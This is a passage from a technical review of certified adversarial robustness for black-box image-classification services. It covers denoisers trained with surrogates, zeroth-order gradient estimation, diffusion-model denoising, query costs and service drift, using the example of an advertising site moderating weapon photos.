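where ℓ_CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that F gives to the label f(x). If the classifier labels the clean photograph "pistol" and gives "pistol" a probability of 0.9 on the denoised copy, the loss is 0.11. If the probability on the denoised copy is only 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

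The stability loss uses the classifier's own prediction on the clean image as its target, so it needs no human labels either. An advertising site could train D on its archive of old uploads without anyone sorting them. However, D also learns to preserve the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels a clean image of a pistol as a hair dryer, the loss rewards D when the denoised image gets the same wrong label.

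Salman and colleagues also trained D with the reconstruction loss and then fine-tuned it with the stability loss. This order suits a customer who relies on a surrogate, because D's output is already close to a natural image by the time the surrogate's gradients are needed.

### Where the surrogate enters

The model's owner can minimise the stability loss by setting F to the real classifier, freezing its weights, and backpropagating through it into D. The site can't backpropagate through the real classifier, so it sets F to a surrogate s and uses the surrogate's gradients instead. The surrogate also supplies the target label on the clean image. Training doesn't involve the service, so the site pays for no queries until it starts to count votes.

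This is the least demanding way to use a surrogate. D learns which details matter to s, and the defense relies on the same details mattering to f, but no term in the loss measures whether they do. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that a customer must know a fair amount about the hidden model to choose s well, and their objection applies fully here.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

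Salman and colleagues tested the method on networks they had full access to, so they could compare a denoiser trained without access to the classifier (the black-box case) with one trained using the classifier's gradients (the white-box case). The ImageNet target was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from the same family as ResNet-110. For CIFAR-10, their released code certifies 500 test images, and its stored results use 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at six ℓ2 radii.

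| Target and denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, black-box | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet, white-box | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

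A classifier itself trained on noisy images does better than any of these. It reaches 52% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and on CIFAR-10, 59% at 0.25 and 45% at 0.5.

Each row of the table combines results from more than one pipeline. With σ at 0.25 and 10,000 copies, no radius can exceed 0.80, so the CIFAR-10 figures at radii of 1.0 and above must come from pipelines with more noise. The site would have to choose one noise level and accept its results at every radius, and heavier noise lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

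The CIFAR-10 results at the largest radii are also weaker than they look, because the program that always answers "frog" scores about 10% there too, given enough copies. The black-box pipeline's 10% at a radius of 1.5 is therefore no evidence of useful robustness, and its 11% at 1.25 is hardly better. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a constant answer would be right about 0.1% of the time, and even the 4% at a radius of 1.5 is a small but real achievement.

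The gains are large on both datasets at the smaller radii. For a customer with no access to the model, the denoiser raises certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 31% on ImageNet and from 3% to 20% on CIFAR-10.

### Why hiding the model costs more on CIFAR-10

At a radius of 0.5, training the denoiser without access to the classifier lowers certified accuracy by 2 percentage points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the white-box denoiser adds 29 points to the undefended figure and the black-box one adds 27, or 93% as much. On CIFAR-10, they add 38 and 17 points, so the black-box denoiser achieves only 45% of the white-box improvement. At a radius of 0.25, it achieves 78% on CIFAR-10.

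The loss on ImageNet was small partly because the surrogates were so similar to the target. They came from the same family of architectures and were trained on the same images. A customer of a commercial service would be unlikely to find such a similar model. The result shows that surrogates can work nearly as well as the real model when they resemble it, but it is weak evidence about surrogates that don't.

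The small gap on ImageNet between the white-box denoiser and those trained with surrogates may be due as much to a weak white-box denoiser as to good surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser reaches 41%, close to the 45% of a classifier trained on noise. On ImageNet it reaches 33%, far short of 52%. Access to the true gradients helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 and much less on ImageNet, so hiding them made less difference on ImageNet. The gap could grow if someone found a better way to train denoisers through a known ImageNet classifier.

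D could also do well on the stability loss in a way that would not carry over to another model. It can identify, to some extent, what the noisy image shows, and could then add faint patterns that make the particular classifier behind it predict that class, much as an attacker does, but in favour of the right answer. Such patterns raise certified accuracy when D is trained with the real classifier, and the certificates are valid. But if D is trained with a surrogate, it would learn patterns that suit the surrogate, and the target might respond to them only weakly. This would fit the CIFAR-10 results, including the steep fall from 45% to 20% between radii of 0.25 and 0.5. At σ = 0.25, certifying these radii requires 84% and 97.7% of the noisy copies to be classified correctly, so a steep fall is expected if the pipeline often reaches the first level but seldom the second.

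More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images, so sampling error could also explain a difference of 2 points, which is ten images, but not one of 21 points, which is 105 images.

### One surrogate or fourteen

If D can learn patterns that suit only one surrogate, training it against several at once should help, because a detail that raises the probability of the right class on many networks is less likely to be a quirk of any one of them. Salman and colleagues wrote a separate program for training with multiple surrogates, and on CIFAR-10 they compared denoisers trained with one surrogate and with 14.

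Even with fourteen surrogates, the best black-box result on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 remained 20%, against 41% with the classifier's own gradients. So the number of surrogates doesn't fully explain the gap. The fourteen networks may share features that the target lacks, and a denoiser trained to work with all of them can't be tailored to any one as closely as the white-box denoiser is to its own classifier.

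For the advertising site, adding surrogates takes only computing time, since public networks are free and training sends no queries. But it might be better to find one surrogate that resembles the service, for instance by model extraction, though that would require queries.

### Worse pictures, better votes

Salman and colleagues found that denoisers trained with the stability loss left visible flaws in the images but yielded more certificates than those trained with the reconstruction loss, which produced cleaner images.

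The two losses explain this. The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so D uses capacity on details such as a plain wall behind the pistol and leaves some blur on the pistol itself. The stability loss penalises only changes that alter the classification, so D can leave artefacts where they don't affect the classifier and sharpen whatever the classifier uses.

The site therefore has to choose a denoiser by sending denoised images to the service and counting how often the labels stay the same, rather than by looking at the output or using photography's usual measures of pixel error. A small pilot is enough to rank two candidates. If one denoiser preserves the service's label on 70% of 1,000 noisy test copies and another on 80%, the difference is far larger than chance would explain, and the 2,000 calls cost a few dollars. The pilot images should be different from those later used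 to report certified accuracy, or the report will be slightly too favourable.

The same finding is a reason for caution when reusing the denoised images. A human moderator should see the original upload, because D may have added details to the image sent to the service.

### Four commercial services

The ResNet experiments only simulate the position of a customer who can query a model but not see it. Salman and colleagues also tested the method on four services whose models they could not see: Microsoft's Azure, Google, Amazon's AWS and Clarifai. They trained the denoisers on ImageNet, and any surrogates they used were unrelated to the services.

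The test set was 100 random images from ImageNet's validation set. According to the instructions in *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the procedure used 20 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100 to count its votes. One more call, on the clean image, provided the correct answer. These services return lists of tags, such as "elephant", "animal" and "grass", so the program used the first tag as the label.

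Salman and colleagues obtained certified predictions from the services by using denoisers, whereas smoothing a service directly gave only trivial guarantees. This is the most relevant result for the advertising site, because a denoiser trained elsewhere made the votes more consistent even though the services' architectures, training images and vocabularies were all unknown.

It is less clear how much the surrogates contribute. The example command in *Certify online Vision API* reads stored answers for a denoiser trained with the reconstruction loss, which uses no surrogate. Almost any competent denoiser should help a service trained on clean photographs. A surrogate can add to that benefit only if it relies on the same image details as the service, and their tasks differ considerably. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, while Azure's tags cover more than 2,000 objects,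 living things, scenes and actions, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Vision pricing*. Using an ImageNet surrogate does not specifically train the denoiser to preserve the details that the service uses to recognize an outdoor scene or a running person.

The definition of a correct answer matters even more. In Microsoft's published code for the experiment, the true label is the service's own first tag on the clean image, not the ImageNet label, so the experiment measured the stability of the answers and not their correctness. A service that returned "indoor" for every photograph would score 100% at the largest radius the procedure allows. There was still a good reason to avoid the ImageNet labels, because a service can correctly return "animal" for a photograph labeled "African elephant" in ImageNet. Services also disagree with one another. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019) compared three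 of them and found that all three gave the same top label to fewer than 5% of the images in each of three collections.

For the same reason, these results are a poor basis for ranking the four services. A service that lists broad tags first will tend to get more unanimous votes than one that lists the exact species first. If a service sometimes answers "elephant" and sometimes "animal", it may split its votes and lose the certificate, although both answers are right. The code also counts an empty reply as a separate label, "None". The theorem allows this, but a certificate for "None" would not help the site much.

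The site could avoid most of these problems by giving each reply a yes-or-no label for whether it lists any weapon with a score above a fixed threshold. Copies tagged "pistol", "revolver" and "gun" would then count as the same vote, and the site could compare the result with its own records of which photographs showed weapons.

### What 100 images and 100 copies leave open

The number of copies limits the radius of each certificate. With σ = 0.12, as in the example command, and a failure probability of 0.001, 100 unanimous votes give the largest possible radius, 0.18. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that covers a change of one step (1/255) to about 2,100 of the 150,528 values, or 1.4% of them. The radius is much smaller when the service labels the copies less consistently. If 80 of the 100 copies receive the winning label, it is about 0.05. With 8,000 votes out of 10,000, it would be about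 0.10, so the small sample roughly halves the radius.

Testing on only 100 images limits what the results show about a service as a whole. If 50 of the images are certified at some radius, the true share among all such photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A sample this size can show that a denoiser helps when the improvement is large, but not whether one training loss beats another by a few points on a particular service, which is the comparison that would show how much the surrogate helps.

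The denoisers were trained and tested on ImageNet photographs. Sellers' pictures, taken indoors on a phone and perhaps with text or a border added, may be harder to denoise. The site would have to test the denoisers on such pictures to find out.

### The price of certifying a service

The four-service experiment was small mainly because every vote costs money. Repeating it on one service takes 12,100 calls, with one call for each of the 100 clean images and 120 for noisy copies of each image. Of those 120 copies, 20 are for the first guess and 100 are for counting. Increasing the counting copies to 10,000 per image would bring the total to 1,002,100 calls.

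AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month and $0.0008 for the next tier. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists the first 1,000 label requests each month as free and the rest, up to five million, at $1.50 per thousand. Clarifai charges $0.0012 per request for a ready-made classification model and $0.0032 for a custom one, which is the price used in the earlier calculations. The latest figure for Azure is $10 per 10,000 tagging calls, which *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded in both 2020 and 2022.

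| Service | Cost of 12,100 calls (100 copies per image) | Cost of 1,002,100 calls (10,000 copies per image) |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $12.10 | $1,002 |
| Google | $16.65 | $1,502 |
| Clarifai | $14.52 | $1,203 |
| Azure (2022 price) | $12.10 | $1,002 |

The small version costs about $55 across all four services, and the large one about $4,700. A company could easily afford the large one as an occasional test, and it more than doubles the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.12, from 0.18 to 0.38. Request limits may still be an obstacle. Clarifai's pay-as-you-go plan allows 100,000 requests a month, so the large version would take more than ten months unless the customer negotiated a higher limit.

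Everyday use costs more than testing. If the site receives 1,000 photographs a day, one call for each costs $30 a month at AWS, which charges the same for moderation labels as for ordinary ones. A vote over 100 noisy copies of each photograph takes three million calls a month and costs $2,600. Some votes would be too close to decide. At the 12% that Cohen and colleagues found with 100 copies, the site's moderators would have to look at 120 photographs a day. A service behind a denoiser would probably leave more undecided than a network trained on noise.

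Prices have not fallen as they have for much other AI. Google charged the same $1.50 per thousand in 2020, and Chen and colleagues found almost no change in the price of any given service over the following two years. The site could save money by sending each upload once, accepting the answer for categories that nobody has a motive to disguise, and paying for the certifying vote only on the rest. But a pistol disguised as a hair dryer could then escape the vote, so the site must choose which uploads to vote on by something the seller can't change by altering the pixels, such as the age of the account.

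### How often the services change

The site would have to pay for certification again whenever the provider replaced its model. Chen and colleagues measured how often services change by sending the same benchmark data to image, speech and text services in different years. Between 2020 and 2022, performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they examined.

Image tagging changed more than most tasks. On COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of object, Chen and colleagues scored each reply by dividing the number of correct tags by the number of distinct tags in the reply and the true list combined. The score of one service, Everypixel, fell from 47% in autumn 2020 to 27% in early 2022, and it returned the same tags both times for fewer than 30% of the images. Over the same period, Microsoft's score rose by about 10 points and Google's by about 1.

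A change to the classifier invalidates its certificates, even if the change is an improvement. Anybody who certified Azure in early 2020, when Salman and colleagues published their code, would have had little reason to trust those certificates two years later. Stable average accuracy doesn't show that the certificates still hold, because an update can correct some answers and make others wrong. In one case, Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of the predictions from Amazon's sentiment analysis service had changed, while its accuracy had changed by only about 1%.

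These figures probably overstate the effect on votes that use only the first tag, since a set of tags counts as changed if any tag in it changes. But small changes in confidence can also reorder the list. If "animal" narrowly overtakes "elephant", the first tag changes even though the service still returns "elephant". *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes services that replace a label with a broader or narrower one, or shift the emphasis from the subject of a picture to its colour or setting. It also reports changes in confidence too large to be statistical noise.

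These services do change over time, but how quickly is less certain. *Losing Confidence in Quality* treats the top label as something that can change from week to week. But when Chen and colleagues repeated their tests after about six months in 2022, the image-tagging services had hardly changed. Over the same months, Google's service for reading text in photographs changed its output on more than 80% of the test images. Tagging services may therefore stay the same for months and then change a lot at once. All of this evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, so a customer today would need to monitor the service they use.

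To check whether the service has changed, the site can keep the denoised files it sent during certification, together with the replies, and resend 100 of them every week, which costs about $0.10 at AWS. Because the files are identical, noise included, an unchanged service will return the same replies unless its answers are randomized. If any reply differs, the site needs to count the votes again. If all 100 match, the site can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such files would now get a different answer, which is weaker than the proof it had on the day of certification. The site can keep its denoiser when the service changes, because the training did not depend on the service's answers.

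## Estimating gradients by queries instead of using a surrogate

A denoiser trained with a surrogate works well only if the surrogate and the service respond similarly to images. In 2022, Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed estimating the missing derivative by querying the service itself, without a surrogate. The customer sends a denoised image, then several slightly altered versions of it, and uses the changes in the scores to work out how to adjust the denoiser. The researchers call the full method ZO-AE-DS, for zeroth-order autoencoder-based denoised smoothing.

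### Whether a surrogate counts as black-box defence

Zhang and colleagues call their setting the "authentic" black-box one, because a customer who picks a surrogate must already know something about the hidden model's type and task. Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*.

The four-service experiment is some evidence against the need to estimate gradients by queries, because denoisers trained without knowledge of the services' models still helped. But it is unclear how much the surrogates contributed, and the services handled everyday photographs, for which there are many public networks. A customer with a more specialised model who found no suitable surrogate could still train the denoiser with the reconstruction loss.

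The query method works only if the service returns detailed scores. Verma and colleagues say that they train on the classifier's probabilities. With labels alone, the measured slope would nearly always be zero, and the five grades that Google's moderation service returns would cause much the same problem. Training with a public surrogate works whatever the service returns.

### Two ways to measure a gradient

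Let z be the transformed image, which has d values, and let g be the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to z. The customer has to estimate g from values of ℓ.

One method picks a random direction u of length 1 and takes a small step μ along it. The quotient (ℓ(z + μu) − ℓ(z))/μ is then close to u·g, the slope of the loss in that direction. Multiplying the slope by u gives a vector along u, which is usually almost perpendicular to g. The average over all directions does point along g, however. By symmetry, the average of uuᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and since u has length 1, that multiple is 1/d. Multiplying by d corrects the length, and averaging over q directions reduces the error:

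ĝ = (d/q) · Σ over i = 1…q of [ (ℓ(z + μuᵢ) − ℓ(z)) / μ ] uᵢ

If μ is small, the estimate from a single direction has squared length d²(u·g)². The average of (u·g)² is ‖g‖²/d, so the average squared length is d‖g‖². Subtracting ‖g‖² for the true gradient leaves an expected squared error of (d − 1)‖g‖². Averaging over q independent directions divides this error by q, so the variance grows in proportion to d/q.

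The other method changes one value at a time. Writing eᵢ for a step in the i-th value alone, the coordinate-wise estimate is

ĝ = Σ over i = 1…d of [ (ℓ(z + μeᵢ) − ℓ(z)) / μ ] eᵢ

This takes d queries, plus one for ℓ(z), and involves no randomness. The only error comes from the curvature of the loss over the step μ. With q = d, the random-direction estimate uses the same number of queries, but the norm of its error is still about that of the gradient, because random directions partly overlap and leave other directions uncovered.

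Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepZero*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with coordinate-wise and random-direction gradient estimates, using the same number of queries for each. Training with the coordinate-wise estimate came close to the accuracy of training with true gradients, and the random-direction estimate did much worse.

### Why 3,072 dimensions are too many

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With 192 random directions, the expected squared error is 16 times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is about four times as long as the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.24. The coordinate-wise estimate would avoid this error but take 3,073 queries for every image at every training step.

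A noisy estimate is still better than a surrogate gradient with the same cosine similarity to the true gradient. The sampling errors are random and tend to cancel over many training steps, while a surrogate that relies on the wrong details pushes the denoiser in the same wrong direction each time. But the errors only cancel if the steps are small, which makes training long. Zhang and colleagues had to cut the initial learning rate of the direct method tenfold to keep it stable.

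Even so, with 192 random directions and ResNet-110 as the target, the direct method certified only 5.06% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.5, about half of what a classifier that always predicts the same class would score. With 100 directions it certified 4.78%, so nearly doubling the queries had almost no effect.

On a real service, rounding would also interfere with the gradient estimate, a problem that the experiments avoided. Zhang and colleagues used a step μ of 0.005. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that step changes a typical value by about 0.02 of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. Rounding would remove most of this change, and what remained would point in a different direction. The advertising site would need a step roughly 40 times as long, which would increase the error from curvature.

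### Compressing the image to 192 numbers

To reduce d, Zhang and colleagues put an autoencoder between the denoiser and the service. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the code), and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. For CIFAR-10, the code has 192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the image.

The customer then treats the decoder and the service together as the black box. To measure a slope, they change the code slightly, decode it, and send the resulting image. With 192 random directions, the error of the gradient estimate falls from four times the gradient's length to about the gradient's length. The coordinate-wise estimate also becomes practical, at 193 queries.

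The customer first trains the autoencoder to reproduce clean images, using ordinary backpropagation and no queries. They then freeze the decoder and train the denoiser and encoder together on a weighted sum of the reconstruction and stability losses. They must freeze the decoder because they measure the gradient only at the code. Updating the decoder would require measuring the gradient at its output, which again has 3,072 values.

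Freezing the decoder lowers certified accuracy only slightly. In a test with true gradients, where Zhang and colleagues could train everything, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 38.88% with the decoder trained and 38.50% with it frozen. Freezing the encoder as well reduced it to 35.68%.

The measured gradient still has to reach the denoiser's weights. Let a be the estimated gradient with respect to the code c, and let θ be the weights of the denoiser and encoder. The chain rule requires the product of a with the Jacobian ∂c/∂θ, a table with one entry for each pair of a weight and a code number. With 500,000 weights, that is 96 million entries per image. The customer can avoid storing it by treating a as a list of constants and forming the single number a·c. Its gradient is

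∇_θ (a·c) = Σ over i of aᵢ ∂cᵢ/∂θ

which is exactly the product required. Standard software computes it in one backward pass without ever building the table.

As with a surrogate, poor gradients during training can shrink the finished pipeline's certified radii but can't make them invalid.

### What the autoencoder adds by itself

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The radius 0 column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

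| Training method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation, 192 random directions | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| Autoencoder, 192 random directions | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
| Autoencoder, 192 coordinates | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| Denoised smoothing, true gradients | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| Autoencoder, true gradients | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |

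At a radius of 0.5, the full method reaches 35.50% certified accuracy, compared with 30.22% for denoised smoothing with true gradients. The two pipelines have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't show that estimated gradients are better than true ones. With true gradients in both, adding the autoencoder raises certified accuracy by 8.3 points. Replacing the true gradients with estimates then lowers it by 3 points, compared with 25 points without the autoencoder.

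Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as an extra smoothing step. That is plausible, since 192 numbers can't preserve all the independent noise on 3,072 values. But compression also discards detail, and the balance between removing noise and losing detail changes with larger images. They ran the same comparison on STL-10, a ten-class set of 96 by 96 photographs, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are certified accuracy in percent at a radius of 0.5.

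| Dataset | Values in image | Values in code | True gradients, no autoencoder | True gradients, autoencoder | Estimated gradients, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 30.22 | 38.50 | 35.50 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 576 | 21.61 | 34.85 | 26.70 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 150,528 | 1,152 | 68.87 | 53.60 | 43.13 |

On STL-10, the autoencoder adds 13 points and estimation removes 8. On ImageNet, where the code is about 130 times smaller than the image, the autoencoder removes 15 points and estimation another 10. Accuracy on unaltered STL-10 test images also falls, from 76.6% for the undefended classifier to 45.67% for the defended pipeline. The advertising site receives photographs at least as large as ImageNet's and could hardly accept such losses.

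Zhang and colleagues also found that training the denoiser from scratch worked better than training it first on the reconstruction loss and then fine-tuning it (35.50% against 26.26% at a radius of 0.5). They attribute this to the pre-trained denoiser getting stuck in a poor local optimum, but their settings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning may hardly have changed the denoiser after the first 80 epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate for fine-tuning started at 0.00001 and dropped tenfold every 40 epochs. Training from scratch started at a rate 100 times higher and lasted three times as long.

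### Defending an image-reconstruction network

The method also works for models that return images instead of labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that rebuilds images of handwritten digits from incomplete measurements, much as medical scanner software does with scans. They attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and measured the root-mean-square pixel error of the output.

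With no attack, the undefended network had an error of 0.112 and the defended one 0.141. Under an attack of ℓ2 length 1, the undefended network's error rose to 0.346, while the defended network's rose only to 0.164. Denoised smoothing with true gradients had an error of 0.168, so using estimated gradients did not noticeably increase the error here.

Direct estimation without the autoencoder also did fairly well, with an error of 0.217 under the same attack. A digit image has only 784 values, about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so 192 directions cover much more of the space. But these figures come from one attack, and the voting certificate covers only labels, not reconstructed images, so a better attack might cause larger errors.

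### Which noise level the experiments used

Zhang and colleagues print the noise variance as σ² = 0.25, which would make σ 0.5. This is probably a misprint for σ = 0.25. Neither their appendix nor their conference slides give another value, but in a follow-up, Verma and colleagues also print σ² = 0.25 for their main experiments, then list σ = 0.5 as a separate, noisier setting. At σ = 0.5, the autoencoder method certifies 25.67% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33.21% in their main table. They also label some of their other results σ = 0.25.

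The steep decline in certified accuracy at larger radii is also consistent with the lower noise. Certifying a radius of 0.75 requires classifying 99.9% of the noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, but only 93% at σ = 0.5. Anyone repeating the experiment should try σ = 0.25 first.

### The bill for training

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 192 queries per image, one epoch takes 9.6 million queries, and the 600 epochs that Zhang and colleagues used take 5.76 billion. The extra query for each image at the unaltered code brings the total to 5.79 billion.

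At AWS's starting price of a tenth of a cent per call, the training queries would cost about $5.8 million before volume discounts. Under Clarifai's pay-as-you-go limit of 100,000 requests a month, training would take about 4,800 years. The experiments were feasible because the "black box" was a small network on the same graphics card. Each epoch took about 29 minutes, so the whole run lasted about 12 days. Denoised smoothing with true gradients took one minute per epoch.

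A pre-trained surrogate avoids these queries entirely, and even an extracted one would need far fewer. Zhang and colleagues reject extraction partly because it takes so many queries, but their own method uses enough to label the CIFAR-10 training set more than 115,000 times. The customer can also store the answers collected for extraction and reuse them in every epoch, whereas answers collected for gradient estimation go out of date as soon as the denoiser changes, because the next step needs gradients at a different point.

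Halving the code to 96 numbers would halve the number of queries, and in a test with true gradients the smaller code lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 only from 38.50% to 37.09%. Using 20 random directions would cut the number of queries to about 600 million, but certified accuracy fell to 17.85%. That is below the 20% that Salman and colleagues reached with surrogates and no training queries, although they chose the best noise level for each radius.

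A denoiser trained on one version of a service is fitted to that version's responses. After an update, the customer would have to test whether those responses still apply and, if they did not, pay for training again.

### A U-Net in place of the denoiser

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with a denoiser trained on a surrogate, or with one trained only on the reconstruction loss, so we can't tell from their results whether the queries were worth making. Verma and colleagues do include a surrogate baseline. On CIFAR-10, they report that a surrogate-trained denoiser certifies 18.20% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33.21% for the autoencoder method. The surrogate-trained denoiser does slightly better on unaltered images (74.89% against 70.90%) and at a radius of 0.75 (14.39% against 12.45%).

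They propose replacing the denoiser with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. Direct connections between stages of equal size carry fine detail past the narrow middle. The network outputs a correction, which is added to the noisy image. They report large gains at a radius of 0.5. With 192 random directions and no autoencoder, the U-Net certifies 38.31% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.01% for the older denoiser. With the autoencoder and the coordinate-wise estimate, it certifies 42.90%. The same setup certifies 47.31% of STL-10 images, compared with 26.10% for Zhang and colleagues' method.

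The comparison does not isolate the effect of the U-Net, because Verma and colleagues also add two terms to the training loss. One rewards similar scores for the clean and denoised images, and the other (maximum mean discrepancy) matches the two sets of images as distributions. When they trained the U-Net and autoencoder with cross-entropy alone, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 36.01%, almost the same as the 35.50% that Zhang and colleagues had reported with the older denoiser. So the added losses, rather than the U-Net, seem to account for most of the improvement in the autoencoder version.

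Their coordinate-wise estimate also compares a step forward with a step back, which takes two queries per coordinate. The 192 they list is therefore 384 queries per image, or 11.5 billion over their 600 epochs.

The baselines raise further doubts. Verma and colleagues report 40.89% for denoised smoothing with true gradients at a radius of 0.5, but Zhang and colleagues found 30.22%. Some of Verma and colleagues' own results are also hard to reconcile. At a radius of 0.75, their autoencoder version certifies 30.23% with a query setting of 20 but only 23.21% with 192, although more queries should give better gradients.

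The jump from 5% to 38% without an autoencoder is the most surprising result, and the paper's explanation doesn't seem sufficient. Verma and colleagues attribute it to lower variance, which they found was about a third as large with the U-Net as with the older denoiser. Tripling the number of random directions would reduce the variance by the same factor, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number nearly tenfold, from 20 to 192, raised the direct method's certified accuracy only from 0.60% to 5.06%. The added losses may also have contributed, but Verma and colleagues tested their effect only with the autoencoder.

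### Removing the autoencoder

*DeepZero*, which shares several authors with the 2022 paper, addresses the loss of detail on large images by dropping the autoencoder. Its training method changes the network's weights one at a time and measures the loss, so it doesn't need a gradient with respect to the image. A network has too many weights to test them all at every step, so the method estimates at the start what share of each layer's weights it needs to update, then draws new random selections in those proportions during training.

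With 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, Chen, Zhang and colleagues certified 61.80% of images from the ten-class ImageNet subset at a radius of 0.5. The autoencoder method had certified 43.13% with the same number of queries, and using true gradients gave 68.87%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 63.60% with the autoencoder to 86.02%, within about three points of the result with true gradients. So most of the loss in accuracy on large images came from the autoencoder rather than the lack of true gradients.

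The number of queries remains the obstacle. The subset has 38,472 training images, so at 1,152 queries each, one epoch takes about 44 million queries, or $44,000 at a tenth of a cent per query. Better estimators may help. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a lower-variance estimator that needed 5.92 times fewer iterations than the standard one to fool a digit classifier. But that test optimised a change to a single image, a much smaller problem than training a denoiser. Even if the whole saving carried over, the CIFAR-10 run would still take nearly a billion queries.

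## Replacing the surrogate with a pretrained diffusion model

Surrogates and estimated gradients both supply information for training a denoiser about the details that the hidden classifier relies on. A denoiser that restored every photograph perfectly would make that information unnecessary, because any classifier that works on clean photographs would also work on its output. Heavy noise permanently destroys some detail, so no denoiser can be perfect, but a strong one might work well enough without that information.

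Diffusion models, the networks behind most modern image generators, are strong denoisers, and some are free to download. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed one in front of an ordinary image classifier and smoothed the combination. Their basic method trains neither network, so it needs no surrogate, gradients or training queries.

### Matching the noise to a time step

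The designers of a diffusion model train it to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. For each training image x, they pick a time step t and mix the image with noise:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

α_t is close to 1 at the earliest steps, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last steps, where it is almost all noise. The network receives x_t and t and estimates the noise, which also gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step, but a defender can apply the network just once.

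Randomized smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so its noisy copies do not have the form that the network expects. Multiplying a copy by √α_t fixes this if the noise then has the right strength, which requires α_tσ² = 1 − α_t, or

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The advertising site would choose σ, solve for α_t and find the matching time step. It would then multiply each noisy copy by √α_t, run the diffusion model on it once to remove the noise, send the result to the service and count the returned label as a vote. The smoothing certificate holds as it does for any other denoiser.

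These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so a σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5. Then α_t = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the site multiplies each noisy copy by √0.8, or about 0.894. In Carlini and colleagues' example noise schedule, α_t reaches 0.8 just under 30% of the way from clean image to pure noise. If the site forgot the change of scale, it would get an α_t of 0.94, and the network would be set for noise only half as strong as the real noise.

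With σ at 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result by any method. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. They report a 30-point improvement over denoised smoothing, measured from the 41% that Kyungmin Lee reached in 2021 with an earlier diffusion model. The improvement over the original denoisers of Salman and colleagues was larger, at 38 to 40 points.

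One diffusion model handles every noise level, so the site could change σ without training anything. With σ at 0.5, the same pipeline certified 67.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, so this value may be a better choice for a customer who wants a single setting. The pipeline did less well at large radii, certifying 13.1% at 3.0, while the best network trained specially for smoothing had reached 23.4%.

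### How much of the gain came from the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues also used a much better classifier than Salman and colleagues did. Later papers tested a diffusion denoiser with the older classifiers, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* gives results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The table compares certified accuracy in percent at a radius of 0.5.

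| Classifier | Denoiser trained with surrogates | Denoiser trained with the classifier's gradients | Pretrained diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 31 | 33 | 49.2 |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 41 | 45.2 |

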